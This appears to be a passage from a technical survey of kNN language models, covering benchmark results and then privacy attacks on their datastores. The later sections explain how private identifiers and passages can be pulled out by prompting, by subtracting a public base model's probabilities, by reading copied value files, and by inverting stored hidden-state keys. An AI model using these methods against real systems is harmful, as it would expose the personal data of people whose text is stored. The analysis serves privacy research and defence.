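Xu and colleagues built every datastore in their main experiments from the base model's training text, so their 55% says nothing about new text. There, a lookup also supplies information that is missing from the weights. *Memory Decoder* shows how this compares with other ways of using the same text. It uses GPT-2 models, which had not trained on Wikipedia, and gives these perplexities on WikiText-103:

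| Method | GPT-2 small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| Datastore lookup | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
| Further training of all weights | 14.76 | 12.78 | 11.10 | 10.16 |
| Mixing in a small network with ordinary training | 15.95 | 14.26 | 13.13 | 12.30 |
| Mixing in a small network that imitates the lookup | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |

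The lookup lowered perplexity by 37% for the smallest model and 21% for the largest. Further training on the same text did slightly better at every size, and even a separate network of 124 million weights gave most of the benefit. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from access to the new text, by whatever route. The comparison probably understates the lookup's benefit, because the lookup's weight was fixed at 0.25, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that a weight of 0.65 worked best on an unfamiliar kind of text.

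The networks in the last two rows both have 124 million weights, but the one trained to reproduce the neighbours' probabilities (soft labels) did better with every base model, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. These probabilities apparently contain useful information about which other words could have come next. Some of the advantage may come from the teacher, since the datastore used for this training came from a copy of GPT-2 XL already trained on WikiText-103.

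Nishida and colleagues also tested on new text, and their results suggest that the gain comes from common words. In a passage about a pop group's music video, for example, the three nearest neighbours for the token *song* all continued with *song*. For a base model trained on little Wikipedia text, such entries can show how Wikipedia articles usually continue. Nishida and colleagues left the same analysis for a base model's own training text to future work, so it remains unknown whether common words account for the gain there too.

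## Checking whether lower perplexity helps in use

In tests, the datastore lookup helped translation a good deal and document classification a little. It made no clear difference to open-ended writing, and on questions that need reasoning it hurt more often than it helped.

### Open-ended writing

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang and colleagues gave each system the first 100 tokens of 5,000 passages from the validation and test articles of WikiText-103 and had it write the next 150 tokens of each. The base model was GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on WikiText-103, and the datastore held the same training text. The lookup lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They also tested TRIME, the model trained to use its lookup, whose perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.5 when it could search its full datastore.

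Both systems generated text by nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, here 80%. Wang and colleagues scored the texts in several ways. MAUVE measures how closely machine-written texts resemble human ones as a set, and RankGen scores how well a continuation fits its prompt. They used the perplexity that GPT-3, a larger model, assigns to the text as a rough guide to fluency, and the overlap between names in the generated text and the real continuation as a rough guide to factual accuracy.

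| System | MAUVE (higher is better) | GPT-3 perplexity (lower is better) | RankGen (higher is better) | Overlap of names (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.773 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 small with lookup | 0.793 | 14.8 | 11.7 | 0.13 |
| TRIME without its datastore | 0.889 | 23.1 | 13.0 | 0.09 |
| TRIME with its datastore | 0.885 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 0.08 |

The lookup's one gain in the table, on MAUVE with GPT-2, disappeared when the program drew from the 40 most probable tokens instead. The plain model then scored 0.807 and the lookup 0.793. The overlap of names didn't improve either, although a datastore ought to supply names.

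Wang and colleagues also hired three English teachers and editors to compare 45 pairs of continuations, one written by GPT-2 small alone and one by the same model with the lookup. The raters preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs, compared with about 11 expected from random guessing. With 135 judgements the margin of error is at least 8 points either way, so the test could have missed a small preference but not a large one. Both systems made bad mistakes. The plain model wrote about a person born in 1584 who was still alive in 1742, and the model with the lookup described a US highway that curves both north-east and north-west.

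One of Wang and colleagues' two explanations is that the lookup helps only a minority of tokens. It raised the probability of the right token at 42% of positions in their test passages, and at fewer than 40% for verbs, pronouns and adjectives. Perplexity can still fall because mixing limits the loss on each of the other tokens. Before the sampling method removes unlikely words, sampling from the mixture with a weight of 0.25 amounts to drawing from the neighbours' distribution a quarter of the time, or for about 37 of the 150 tokens. Mixing doesn't limit the damage from a bad draw in generated text, because the model has to continue from it.

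Their other explanation concerns the queries. Every query comes from human-written text when perplexity is measured, but the queries come increasingly from the system's own output when it generates text, and that output may resemble nothing in the datastore. Wang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the neighbours' distribution and the base model's, which measures how widely each spreads its probability. As the text grew longer, the neighbours' entropy rose faster than the base model's, and the two distributions moved further apart. Higher entropy shows that the lookup is less certain, but doesn't directly show that it makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the lookup makes it harder for a model to recover from an error, because the neighbours of a flawed passage favour more text like it.

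The experiment covers only Wikipedia text and a small base model that had already trained on everything in the datastore. The lookup might help more with writing when the datastore holds text that is new to the model, which is also when it lowers perplexity most.

### Classification

To use a language model as a classifier without further training, a program turns the input into a prompt and compares the model's probabilities for a few label words. For a film review, it can add "It was" and check whether *great* or *terrible* is the more probable next word. In *kNN-Prompt*, Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022) tried this on nine tasks with GPT-2 large and a datastore of 465 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews.

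The plain lookup raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%. Even with 1,024 neighbours, it gave a label word any probability less than half the time. Shi and colleagues therefore let related words count towards a label, so a neighbour followed by *silly* counts for *terrible*. This raised the share of labels with some probability to 78%. They also corrected for words that are likely regardless of the input, by dividing each label word's probability after the full prompt by its probability after "It was" alone. With the lookup and both changes, accuracy reached 69.6%.

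That is 13.4 points above the base model, but most of the gain doesn't need a datastore:

| Scoring method | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Label words only | 56.2% | 56.6% |
| Related words count too | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Correction for likely words | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Both changes | 67.1% | 69.6% |

The lookup itself contributes 2.5 points to the full method, and it contributed less when the prompt included four solved examples. On the three tasks Shi and colleagues tried this way, the full method beat the plain model by 0.4 to 1.2 points, about as much as the scores varied with the choice of examples.

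Geng and colleagues repeated the classification tests with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, using both of these scoring changes where they could. With their general datastore, average accuracy over nine tasks rose by 0.7 points for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Llama 3, and fell by 0.3 for Mistral. They conclude that the lookup helps with tasks of this kind, but on average it had very little effect on the two stronger models. The biggest gain, 7.1 points for Llama 3 on CommitmentBank, amounts to four questions in a test of 56. Llama 3 lost 9.4 points on a similar test of whether one sentence follows from another.

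Some of the gains are also accidental. Geng and colleagues found one case in which a datastore of mathematics textbooks corrected Llama 2's misclassification of a positive review. The retrieved passages were unrelated to the review but happened to continue with positive words.

### Questions that need reasoning

Geng and colleagues then ran 11 tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity and used them for every test. The table shows some of the scores without the lookup and with the general datastore.

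| Test | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) | 23.18 → 22.53 | 23.64 → 24.00 | 20.63 → 20.58 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two facts) | 22.72 → 22.53 | 25.14 → 24.48 | 20.96 → 20.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.81 → 38.31 | 44.88 → 43.94 | 46.42 → 46.16 |
| GSM8K (school word problems in mathematics) | 14.83 → 12.05 | 45.72 → 44.28 | 36.30 → 36.45 |
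| BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) | 30.69 → 32.08 | 39.67 → 39.01 | 43.37 → 42.69 |

Across all 11 tests and three models, the score fell in 27 of 33 cases, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Most of the falls are under one point, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single result. The mathematics datastore hurt GSM8K scores less than the general one, but Llama 2's score still fell to 13.48. Mistral gained slightly with either datastore, which Geng and colleagues attribute to chance because the lookup barely changed its answers.

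### One lookup, one next word

For example, the system failed on a HotpotQA question that asks which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi lived after he became earl of Northumbria. The answer requires two facts: Copsi went to York, and York stands where the Ouse meets the Foss. The lookup found a passage for each, but a neighbour contributes only the word that followed it, so the system could not use *York* from one passage to choose the other. A third neighbour, about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, was followed by *founded*. The neighbours' distribution gave *founded* a probability of 0.15 and *Ouse* 0.04, and after mixing *founded* was still ahead, at 0.08 to 0.03.

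In other examples the lookup replaced a correct answer with a wrong one:

- The base model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK. The lookup found a passage in which *Asda* follows "Supermarket giant", and the system answered Asda.
- Asked for an actor who appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, it retrieved names from passages about *Stargate SG-1* alone and chose the wrong actor.
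- Asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, it retrieved numbers from passages about delivery routes and passwords, and answered 10.

In each case the neighbours' next words were of the right kind for the sentence, whether a supermarket, an actor's name or a number. Choosing the correct one required a comparison or calculation that the stored words do not contain.

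A poor choice of interpolation weight doesn't explain these failures. Geng and colleagues took a few questions from HotpotQA and the science test OpenBookQA, and searched for the weight that gave the correct answers the highest probability. The search started at 0.5 and ended close to 0, so the general datastore gave little or no help on these questions.

To see how much was due to the search, Geng and colleagues built datastores that included the test questions and their answers, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The scores are for Llama 3.

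| Test | Perplexity alone | With the answer among the neighbours | Score alone | With the answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80% | 95.60% |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64% | 46.40% |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14% | 49.85% |

Although perplexity improved greatly, the system scored below 50% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On OpenBookQA, where it picks from a list of possible answers, raising the probability of the right one was nearly enough. When it has to write the answer, the right word must also be more probable than every other word. With a weight of 0.1, even neighbours that all agree raise a word's probability by at most 0.1, and the base model may prefer another word by more than that.

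Better retrieval would help, since the scores on both written tests roughly doubled. Those scores are the upper limit for this way of mixing at the weights tested, and a system that gave more weight to close matches might score higher.

### Translation and new subject matter

In machine translation, the source sentence determines what the output should mean, so the lookup only has to help with the wording. *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a translation version of the kNN-LM called kNN-MT. Each key represents a source sentence and the translation so far, and the value is the next token of the translation. Prediction works as in a kNN-LM, usually with 64 neighbours.

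Researchers added the lookup to a German–English system that had won a 2019 translation competition. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. Each datastore holds translations of the same kind of text as the test.

| Text | Base system | With lookup | Tokens in the datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 37.59 | 39.08 | 770 million |
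| Medical | 39.91 | 54.35 | 5.7 million |
| Legal | 45.71 | 61.78 | 18.3 million |
| Computing | 37.98 | 45.82 | 3.1 million |
| Koran | 16.30 | 19.45 | 0.45 million |
| Subtitles | 29.21 | 31.73 | 159 million |

The base system had trained on the news data, so its gain on news is like the 2019 gain on WikiText-103. On the other five kinds of text, a single datastore holding all six collections raised the average from 33.82 to 43.04. Earlier researchers had reached an average of at most 41.26 by training on these five kinds of text. A datastore of news alone raised the average only to 34.89, so most of the gain came from having relevant translations to look up. Searching billions of entries made translation about a hundred times slower.

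The method also works for languages with few existing translations, though the gains are smaller. Stap's *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025) reports experiments, first published in 2023, that translate TED talks from 51 languages into English. Average BLEU rose from 23.4 to 27.0. Bulgarian, with 4.7 million datastore entries, gained 5.1 points, while Belarusian, with 116,000, gained 1.7, from 19.2 to 20.9.

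Stap found that datastores from related languages improved Belarusian translation. A datastore of Ukrainian talks raised the score to 22.4, and one that combined 12 Slavic languages raised it to 23.1. Adding all the other languages made the datastore four times larger and translation 5.3 times slower, with a slightly worse result. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) is an example of ongoing research on the speed problem.

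For classification, swapping the datastore can work about as well as further training. Shi and colleagues compared the two on three tasks, using the same reviews or news either as a datastore or as training text for GPT-2 large. On customer reviews, the lookup scored 84.3% and further training scored 84.1%. The scores were 78.2% and 77.8% on film reviews, and 60.0% and 61.1% on detecting partisan news. On customer reviews, a datastore of 6 million tokens of similar text worked better than the mixed datastore of 465 million.

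### Lookup compared with passages in the prompt

*MLP Memory* compares the kNN-LM with RAG, which puts retrieved passages in the prompt. Both use the same Wikipedia text of about 5 billion tokens, and RAG retrieved five passages per question. The last column is an average over nine classification tasks, which were run only with Mistral and used a different datastore.

| Method | Llama 2, five question sets | Mistral, five question sets | Mistral, classification |
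|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.81 | 32.12 | 67.86 |
| kNN-LM | 33.16 | 32.57 | 68.50 |
| Passages in the prompt | 32.94 | 33.38 | 70.79 |

The methods have similar averages but very different results on individual tests. A lookup with a small weight can have little effect, good or bad, and the kNN-LM never changed a question-answering score by more than 1.4 points. Putting passages in the prompt raised Mistral's score on HotpotQA from 20.96 to 29.77, which fits the idea that a model can combine facts when it reads them as text. But irrelevant or confusing passages can mislead a model badly, and passages in the prompt lowered Llama 2's score on HotpotQA from 22.72 to 19.60 and on Natural Questions from 23.18 to 14.60.

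The paper's method competes with both, and its set-up may have put the lookup at a disadvantage, because it fixed the lookup's weight at 0.1 but tuned the weight of its own network for each task. Still, the datastore was about eight times larger than the one Geng and colleagues used, and Llama 2 scored 23.16 on Natural Questions with the lookup and 23.18 without it. A larger datastore alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

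Putting retrieved passages in the prompt was also faster. Based on the speeds in the paper, the kNN-LM took about 2.2 times as long to produce its first token, and the prompt-based system then wrote about four times as many tokens per second because it searches only once per question.

### Old models and narrow uses

Even Llama 3, one of the newest base models in these tests, solved fewer than half of the GSM8K problems, while leading models now solve almost all of them. The lookup improved both perplexity and classification less for Llama 3 and Mistral than for GPT-2, so there is little reason to expect a plain lookup to help a current model much on general tasks.

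*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* shows that a small fall in perplexity can come with a larger gain on a suitable task. For the model trained on child-like text, the lookup lowered perplexity by only 4%, from 14.88 to 14.30, but accuracy on relative clauses rose from 0.68 to 0.78. For GPT-2 XL, perplexity fell by 15% and accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.84. The relative-clause task compares the probabilities of two finished sentences, so the system does not generate any text.

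*kNNProxy* (April 2026) applies the lookup to another task of this kind, detecting text written by a language model. It uses a datastore to bring a small model's probabilities closer to those of a stronger model, and the detector works from these probabilities. A detector doesn't continue its own output, so it avoids the unreliable queries that Wang and colleagues found in long generated texts.

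## Testing what an outsider can extract

An outsider can try to get private text out of a datastore by sending prompts to the finished system or by obtaining a copy of its files. In the published tests, prompting recovered only a small part of the private text, but a copy of the files would expose nearly all of it.

### How one stored phone number surfaces

Suppose a company's datastore includes an email in which someone wrote "you can reach me at" and then a ten-digit phone number. The base model has never seen this email. It can tell that a digit comes next but not which one, so it gives each digit a probability of 0.1. (The example treats every digit as one token, although real vocabularies often group several digits together.)

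An outsider now types the same words. The query falls close to the key stored just before the number's first digit. If that neighbour is much closer than all the others, it receives nearly all the weight, and the kNN distribution gives its digit a probability of about 1. At λ = 0.25, the final probability of the right digit is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

and that of every other digit is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, therefore picks the right digit. The system adds that digit to the text, and the next query resembles the next stored position. After ten lookups the system has written out the whole number.

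Random sampling makes this much less likely on any single attempt. The chance of drawing all ten correct digits is 0.325 to the power 10, or about 1 in 76,000. But the base model alone would produce the number only once in 10 billion attempts.

Greedy decoding leaks the right digit unless the base model's probability for some other digit exceeds its probability for the right one by more than λ ÷ (1 − λ). That margin is one third at λ = 0.25 and one ninth at λ = 0.1. When the base model gives every digit the same probability, as in the example, any λ above 0 is enough to cause the leak.

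The example assumes that one stored entry dominates the neighbours. In a real mailbox, many phone numbers follow words like these, so the weight for the first digit may be spread over several of them. The system may then reproduce one of the numbers, or start one and finish with another. An attacker gets a list of candidates and has to work out which are real.

The lookup's weakness with rare words does little to protect strings of digits, because digits are among the most common tokens in most collections. Only their order is rare, and the datastore records that order exactly.

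### Subtracting the base model

An attacker who sees exact probabilities can do more than read the system's output, provided that the base model is public. The attacker runs the same base model on the same prompt and so knows its probability for every token. With 1,024 neighbours, nearly all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary have no neighbour, and the system gives each of these exactly 1 − λ times the base model's probability. In the example, the wrong digits have 0.075 where the base model has 0.1. The ratio is 0.75, so λ must be 0.25. The attacker can then recover the kNN distribution by rearranging the mixing formula:

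p_kNN(y) = [p(y) − (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)] ÷ λ

For the right digit, this gives (0.325 − 0.075) ÷ 0.25 = 1. The attacker can therefore follow the stored text even at positions where the mixture ranks another token first. A small λ doesn't prevent this, although rounding in the reported probabilities eventually would as λ shrinks. The attacker needs the same base model to do the calculation, so it fails against a system whose base model has private weights. It is also of little use against a service that returns only text.

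### What the attacker can see

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence on prompting in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, which appears to be the only published extraction test of a kNN-LM. They imagine a company, such as a bank, that builds a kNN-LM from its own documents and offers it to the public online. The attacker can submit any text and receive next-token probabilities, which are enough to generate completions of a prompt and compute the perplexity of any passage. The attacker can't see the model's weights or the datastore.

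The tests leave out systems built for one person, such as an email autocompleter that combines a public model with the user's own mailbox. Nobody else can send prompts to such a system, so an outsider cannot attack it this way.

They define a text as extractable if some prompt makes it the system's most likely continuation. The phone number in the example meets this definition. They tested targeted attacks, which look for phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses, and untargeted attacks, which look for any stored passage.

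### How the attack works

Both attacks follow a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2021 for ordinary language models. The attacker has the system write many texts, then ranks them by how likely they are to come from the private data.

For the untargeted attack, Huang and colleagues prompted each system with random pieces of web pages and collected 100,000 candidates. For the targeted attack, they used phrases that often come before an identifier, such as "If you have any questions, please call" or "Please visit our web site at", and collected 10,000.

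Ranking by perplexity alone would put common phrases at the top, because any model predicts them easily. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the system's perplexity on each candidate by that of a second model that had no access to the private data. A stock phrase with a perplexity of 5 under both models has a ratio of 1. A sentence from a private email with a perplexity of 10 under the attacked system and 50 under the other model has a ratio of 0.2, so it ranks above the stock phrase.

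The researchers kept the best 1,000 candidates from the targeted attack and counted how many different identifiers from the private data appeared in them. They kept the best 5,000 from the untargeted attack and compared each with the most similar private text using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. A candidate that scored above 0.5 counted as a good reconstruction. They used the private data only to score the results, not to carry out the attack.

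The ranking step is a form of membership inference, which means judging whether a system has seen a given text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that text that comes out word for word must have been in the data, but that not everything in the data comes out. It also describes reliable membership inference on large language models as extremely difficult. Huang and colleagues' attack could therefore generate a real phone number but rank it too low to pick it out, and an identifier that the attack missed isn't necessarily safe.

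### Results on company emails

The private data was the Enron collection, about 500,000 emails written by employees of the Enron Corporation. Huang and colleagues kept only the body of each email. The public model was the smallest GPT-2, and they also fine-tuned a copy of it on the emails. They set the lookup temperature to 1 and chose k and λ for each system by perplexity on held-out emails.

| System | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
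|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with a datastore of the emails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with a datastore of the emails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

In the first row, the attack recovered nothing from the public model, which had seen no Enron emails as far as the attack could show. The recoveries in the other rows must therefore come from the private emails and not from phrases that any model would produce.

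Huang and colleagues' pattern search could find 3,775 different identifiers in the emails, and even the leakiest system revealed only 1.4% of them.

| Identifier | In the emails | Fine-tuned | Public with datastore | Fine-tuned with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 1,621 | 11 | 11 | 25 (1.5%) |
| Email addresses | 758 | 14 | 16 | 23 (3.0%) |
| Web addresses | 1,396 | 3 | 8 | 6 (0.4%) |

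Huang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts, a modest number for a public service, and the prompts were general phrases that would suit any company's emails. An attacker who sent more prompts, or who knew employees' names and how they sign their messages, would probably recover a larger share. But the attacker doesn't know which candidates are real, and only 54 of 1,000 candidates were genuine identifiers.

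Huang and colleagues don't report how often the recovered identifiers appear in the emails. A helpdesk number repeated in hundreds of messages is easier to extract than one that a single person wrote once. Most phone numbers in the collection must be rare, because the 1,921 emails that contain a phone number include 1,621 different ones. But the 54 recovered numbers could be mostly the common ones, so the results don't measure how often an outsider could extract a secret stored only once.

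They also recovered the identifiers without learning whose they were. A phone number reveals less without a name, but they point out that an attacker could often find the owner from other public information.

### Does a datastore leak more than fine-tuning?

Huang and colleagues conclude that a kNN-LM with a private datastore leaks more identifiers and passages than an ordinary model trained on the same private data. Their figures support part of this conclusion.

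Adding a datastore to the fine-tuned model nearly doubled the number of identifiers recovered, from 28 to 54. If each recovery were independent of the others, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 9, but the actual difference was 26. The number of passages recovered rose only from 620 to 656, which is about as much as chance would produce.

The conclusion is weaker for the choice engineers more often face, between fine-tuning a public model on private text and putting the text in a datastore. On the Enron emails, the datastore leaked 35 identifiers and the fine-tuned model leaked 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both leaked the same number of phone numbers, and most of the difference came from web addresses, usually the least sensitive of the three types of identifier. The datastore leaked fewer passages, 591 against 620, but this difference could also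 be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack on 4,500 medical transcriptions, which are doctors' notes on examinations and patients' histories. The difference between fine-tuning and a datastore was much larger there:

| System | Perplexity | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 23.83 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the transcriptions | 12.00 | 769 |
| Public model with a datastore of the transcriptions | 9.70 | 122 |
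| Fine-tuned model with a datastore of the transcriptions | 6.61 | 812 |

The public model with a datastore leaked less than a sixth as many passages as the fine-tuned model and predicted better. Huang and colleagues write that the medical results match those on emails. That is true of the fine-tuned model with a datastore, which leaked most on both collections, but the third row contradicts their claim.

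The paper doesn't explain the gap between 122 and 769. Part of it may come from the prompts. A model fine-tuned on medical notes has learned to write them and may do so whatever the prompt. A datastore contributes something specific only when the query resembles a stored context, and random web text rarely resembles a clinical note. The Enron datastore is much larger and more varied (one of the published examples reads like a market report), so a web prompt is more likely to closely match something in it. If this explanation is right, an attacker who opened with clinical phrases would recover more than 122 passages from the medical datastore. The targeted attack on emails did use prompts that resemble stored text, and there the datastore leaked at least as much as fine-tuning.

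The measure may also overstate the attack's success on the fine-tuned model, because clinical notes reuse standard sentences. Two of the five transcriptions that Huang and colleagues print are ultrasound reports with similar findings in a similar order. A model that has learned this standard wording could score above 0.5 on ROUGE-L without reproducing any patient's details. Scoring the candidates against notes the model had never seen would show how much of the total comes from standard wording.

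The public model in the medical test had probably already been trained on medical text. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues list a perplexity of 31.42 for a public model based on Wikipedia and 23.83 for one based on published summaries of patient cases. The table also gives 23.83. A hospital that started from a general model would see a higher perplexity with its datastore than one that started from a medical model, 14.75 in the same comparison.

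These results suggest that a public model with a private datastore is safer than fine-tuning when the concern is leaking whole passages. When the concern is identifiers, the datastore is no safer and may be slightly worse. Combining fine-tuning with a datastore gives the best predictions but leaks the most. Huang and colleagues also tested defences, such as replacing identifiers before storing the text and using different models for keys and queries.

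These experiments used a model with 124 million weights and a single attack from 2021. Huang and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to systems that retrieve whole passages. No comparable test exists for a kNN-LM with a recent base model. The attack also did not use the subtraction described above, which would work against the public model with a datastore if the service returned full probabilities. The 35 identifiers and 122 passages extracted from this kind of system may therefore understate the risk.

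### A copied datastore: the values

An attacker who has the datastore's files doesn't need to prompt the system. An employee could copy the files, a thief could take a backup, or a hosting company could read them on its own machines. Sometimes the owner shares them deliberately. Abouelenein and Torki, motivated by assistants that run on people's own devices and need a datastore, add noise to a datastore so that its owner can release it.

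The values are the easiest part to read, because each one is just a token's number in the vocabulary, so turning the file back into text takes little work. *Build FAISS index for k-NN search*, a tutorial version of the kNN-LM, goes through the training text batch by batch and writes the keys to one file and the values, as plain integers, to another. Shi and colleagues' code also begins by saving a file of keys and a file of next tokens.

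An attacker can read such a file by looking up each number in the model's vocabulary, which is public for any public model, and joining the resulting pieces. With the tutorial code, the pieces may be out of order, because the program holds the text as a two-dimensional grid and adjacent values in the file can come from different parts of the collection. The pattern is regular, so reading the file at a fixed interval would restore the original order.

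The values for the 103 million entries of a WikiText-103 datastore also take less than 1 GB, compared with about 400 GB for keys stored at 4 bytes per number, so copying only the values is much quicker and attracts less attention. The two files can be distributed separately. For example, the instructions for RetoMaton, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, include a download link for a file of WikiText-103 values. Sharing values from Wikipedia is harmless, but a file of values from the Enron emails would contain all 3,775 identifiers, compared with the 54 that the best prompting attack recovered, and a simple pattern search would find them in seconds.

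Shuffling the datastore's entries would break up the text without affecting the lookup, which doesn't depend on their order. This doesn't work for Alon and colleagues' RetoMaton, because anyone with the files can follow its pointers from one word to the next. Shuffling also leaves each value next to its key, and the keys carry information about the text that came before.

### Recovering text from the keys

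An owner might protect the values but treat the keys as harmless numbers, especially when using a hosted search service. The owner could send the service only the keys, receive the entry numbers of the nearest neighbours, and look up the next tokens privately. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same arrangement for document search, where companies send vectors to an outside database but keep the documents.

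The keys of a kNN-LM are hidden states, and they give poor protection in this arrangement. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer language model almost never gives two different texts the same hidden state. The proof treats the hidden state as a smooth function of the model's weights. It shows that random initial weights have zero probability of giving any two different texts the same hidden state, and that ordinary training can't move the weights to values that do. Exceptions have to be built by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

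The proof doesn't show how far apart the hidden states are, and a difference too small to measure would be useless to an attacker. The researchers computed the hidden states of 100,000 texts in several models, compared all 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. In the last layer, where a kNN-LM's keys come from, the closest pair was 0.62 apart for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 1.27 apart for Mistral with 7 billion. In the first layer, the closest pairs were only 0.001 and 0.002 apart.

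Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this result to recover text. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the tokens before it, so an attacker can work forward from the start:

1. Take the hidden state stored for the first position. Run the model on candidate first tokens until one produces the same state.
2. Keep that token and move to the second position. Run the model on the known first token followed by each candidate, until one matches the second state.
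3. Continue to the end of the text.

SIPIT uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first at each position, instead of trying every token in the vocabulary. On 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small, it recovered every token correctly and took 28 seconds per text on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Ten of the texts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense and would also work on a password or an account number.

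SIPIT needs one hidden state for every position, all from the same layer, and the uncompressed keys of a kNN-LM provide this. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't test datastore keys, which usually come from just before the last feed-forward network, after normalisation. This shouldn't matter much, because the attacker can compute the same vector for each candidate token and compare it with the stored key.

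The attack requires the weights of the model that computed the keys. Anyone can get these if the model is public, and otherwise they are probably on the same server as the datastore. The attacker also needs the keys from the beginning of a text. If the builder processed text in long stretches but saved no keys for the opening tokens, the attacker has to guess those tokens before the method can start. Emails and medical notes are short, so a builder would normally save keys for nearly all of each one.

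Shuffling the keys would slow the attack but not stop it, because the attacker could compute the hidden state for each possible next token and search the stolen file for an exact match.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search method on the last layer of GPT-2 small. It adjusts an artificial input vector until the model produces the target hidden state, then picks the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly, and 97.5% when it checked more candidates. SIPIT was more accurate on the same kind of text and much faster, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 to 30.6. With Słowikowski and Majewski's method, however, an attacker can identify and discard failed recoveries without seeing the original text. After the first wrong token, the mismatch with the stored hidden states jumps and stays high,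 and by the end of the text it is about ten billion times higher than for a correct recovery.

At 0.65 seconds per token, one graphics card would take about two years to recover all 103 million tokens of a WikiText-103 datastore, and a thousand cards would take less than a day. Longer texts would take more time per token. An attacker interested in particular documents would need far less time, since a single email takes minutes.

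### Compressed keys

Most large datastores keep only compressed keys in memory, and some owners delete the full keys. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still works on inexact hidden states, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two most similar candidates. Rounding to half precision probably keeps the error that small. Compressing to 64 bytes may not, because it leaves an average of half a bit for each of a key's 1,024 numbers.

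The tests recovered every token from versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 with compressed weights, but the hidden states themselves weren't compressed, so it's still unclear whether compressing them would prevent recovery.

An attacker could probably still recover some text from compressed keys. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 16 bits, and the compressed key has 512. The attacker can also compress each candidate token's hidden state with the same codes and discard the candidates that don't match. If several tokens share a code, a language model could pick the most plausible one. This would work better for ordinary prose than for phone numbers, where every digit is equally plausible.

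The search index also stores an entry number with each compressed key. In the tutorial code, these numbers follow the order in which the program saved the text, so a copy of the index preserves that order even without the file of values.

### Comparison with one vector per passage

Systems that retrieve passages usually store one vector per passage, which gives an attacker less information. Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can often still recover the text. Their method, Vec2Text, trains a network to guess a text from its vector. It then computes the vector of the guess, compares it with the stored vector, and uses a second network to correct the guess, repeating these steps up to 50 times. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model, which turns passages into vectors, but doesn't need its weights, so the method works on commercial services.

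They also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones. From vectors of 32-token extracts, it recovered 89% of full names and 26% of extracts word for word. It recovered names more reliably than the surrounding medical detail, which is a privacy problem because names in real notes identify patients.

The table compares these attacks with the ones on per-token hidden states.

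| Attack | Stored vectors | Length of text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | One per token, GPT-2 small | 20 tokens | 100% |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | One per token, GPT-2 small | 10 tokens | 97.5% |
| Morris and colleagues | One per passage, open model | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | One per passage, OpenAI model | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | One per passage, OpenAI model | 81 tokens on average | 8% |

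Recovering a passage from a single vector quickly gets harder as the passage gets longer, because the vector has a fixed size. A kNN-LM stores a vector for every token, so a longer text gives the attacker more to recover but also more vectors to recover it from.

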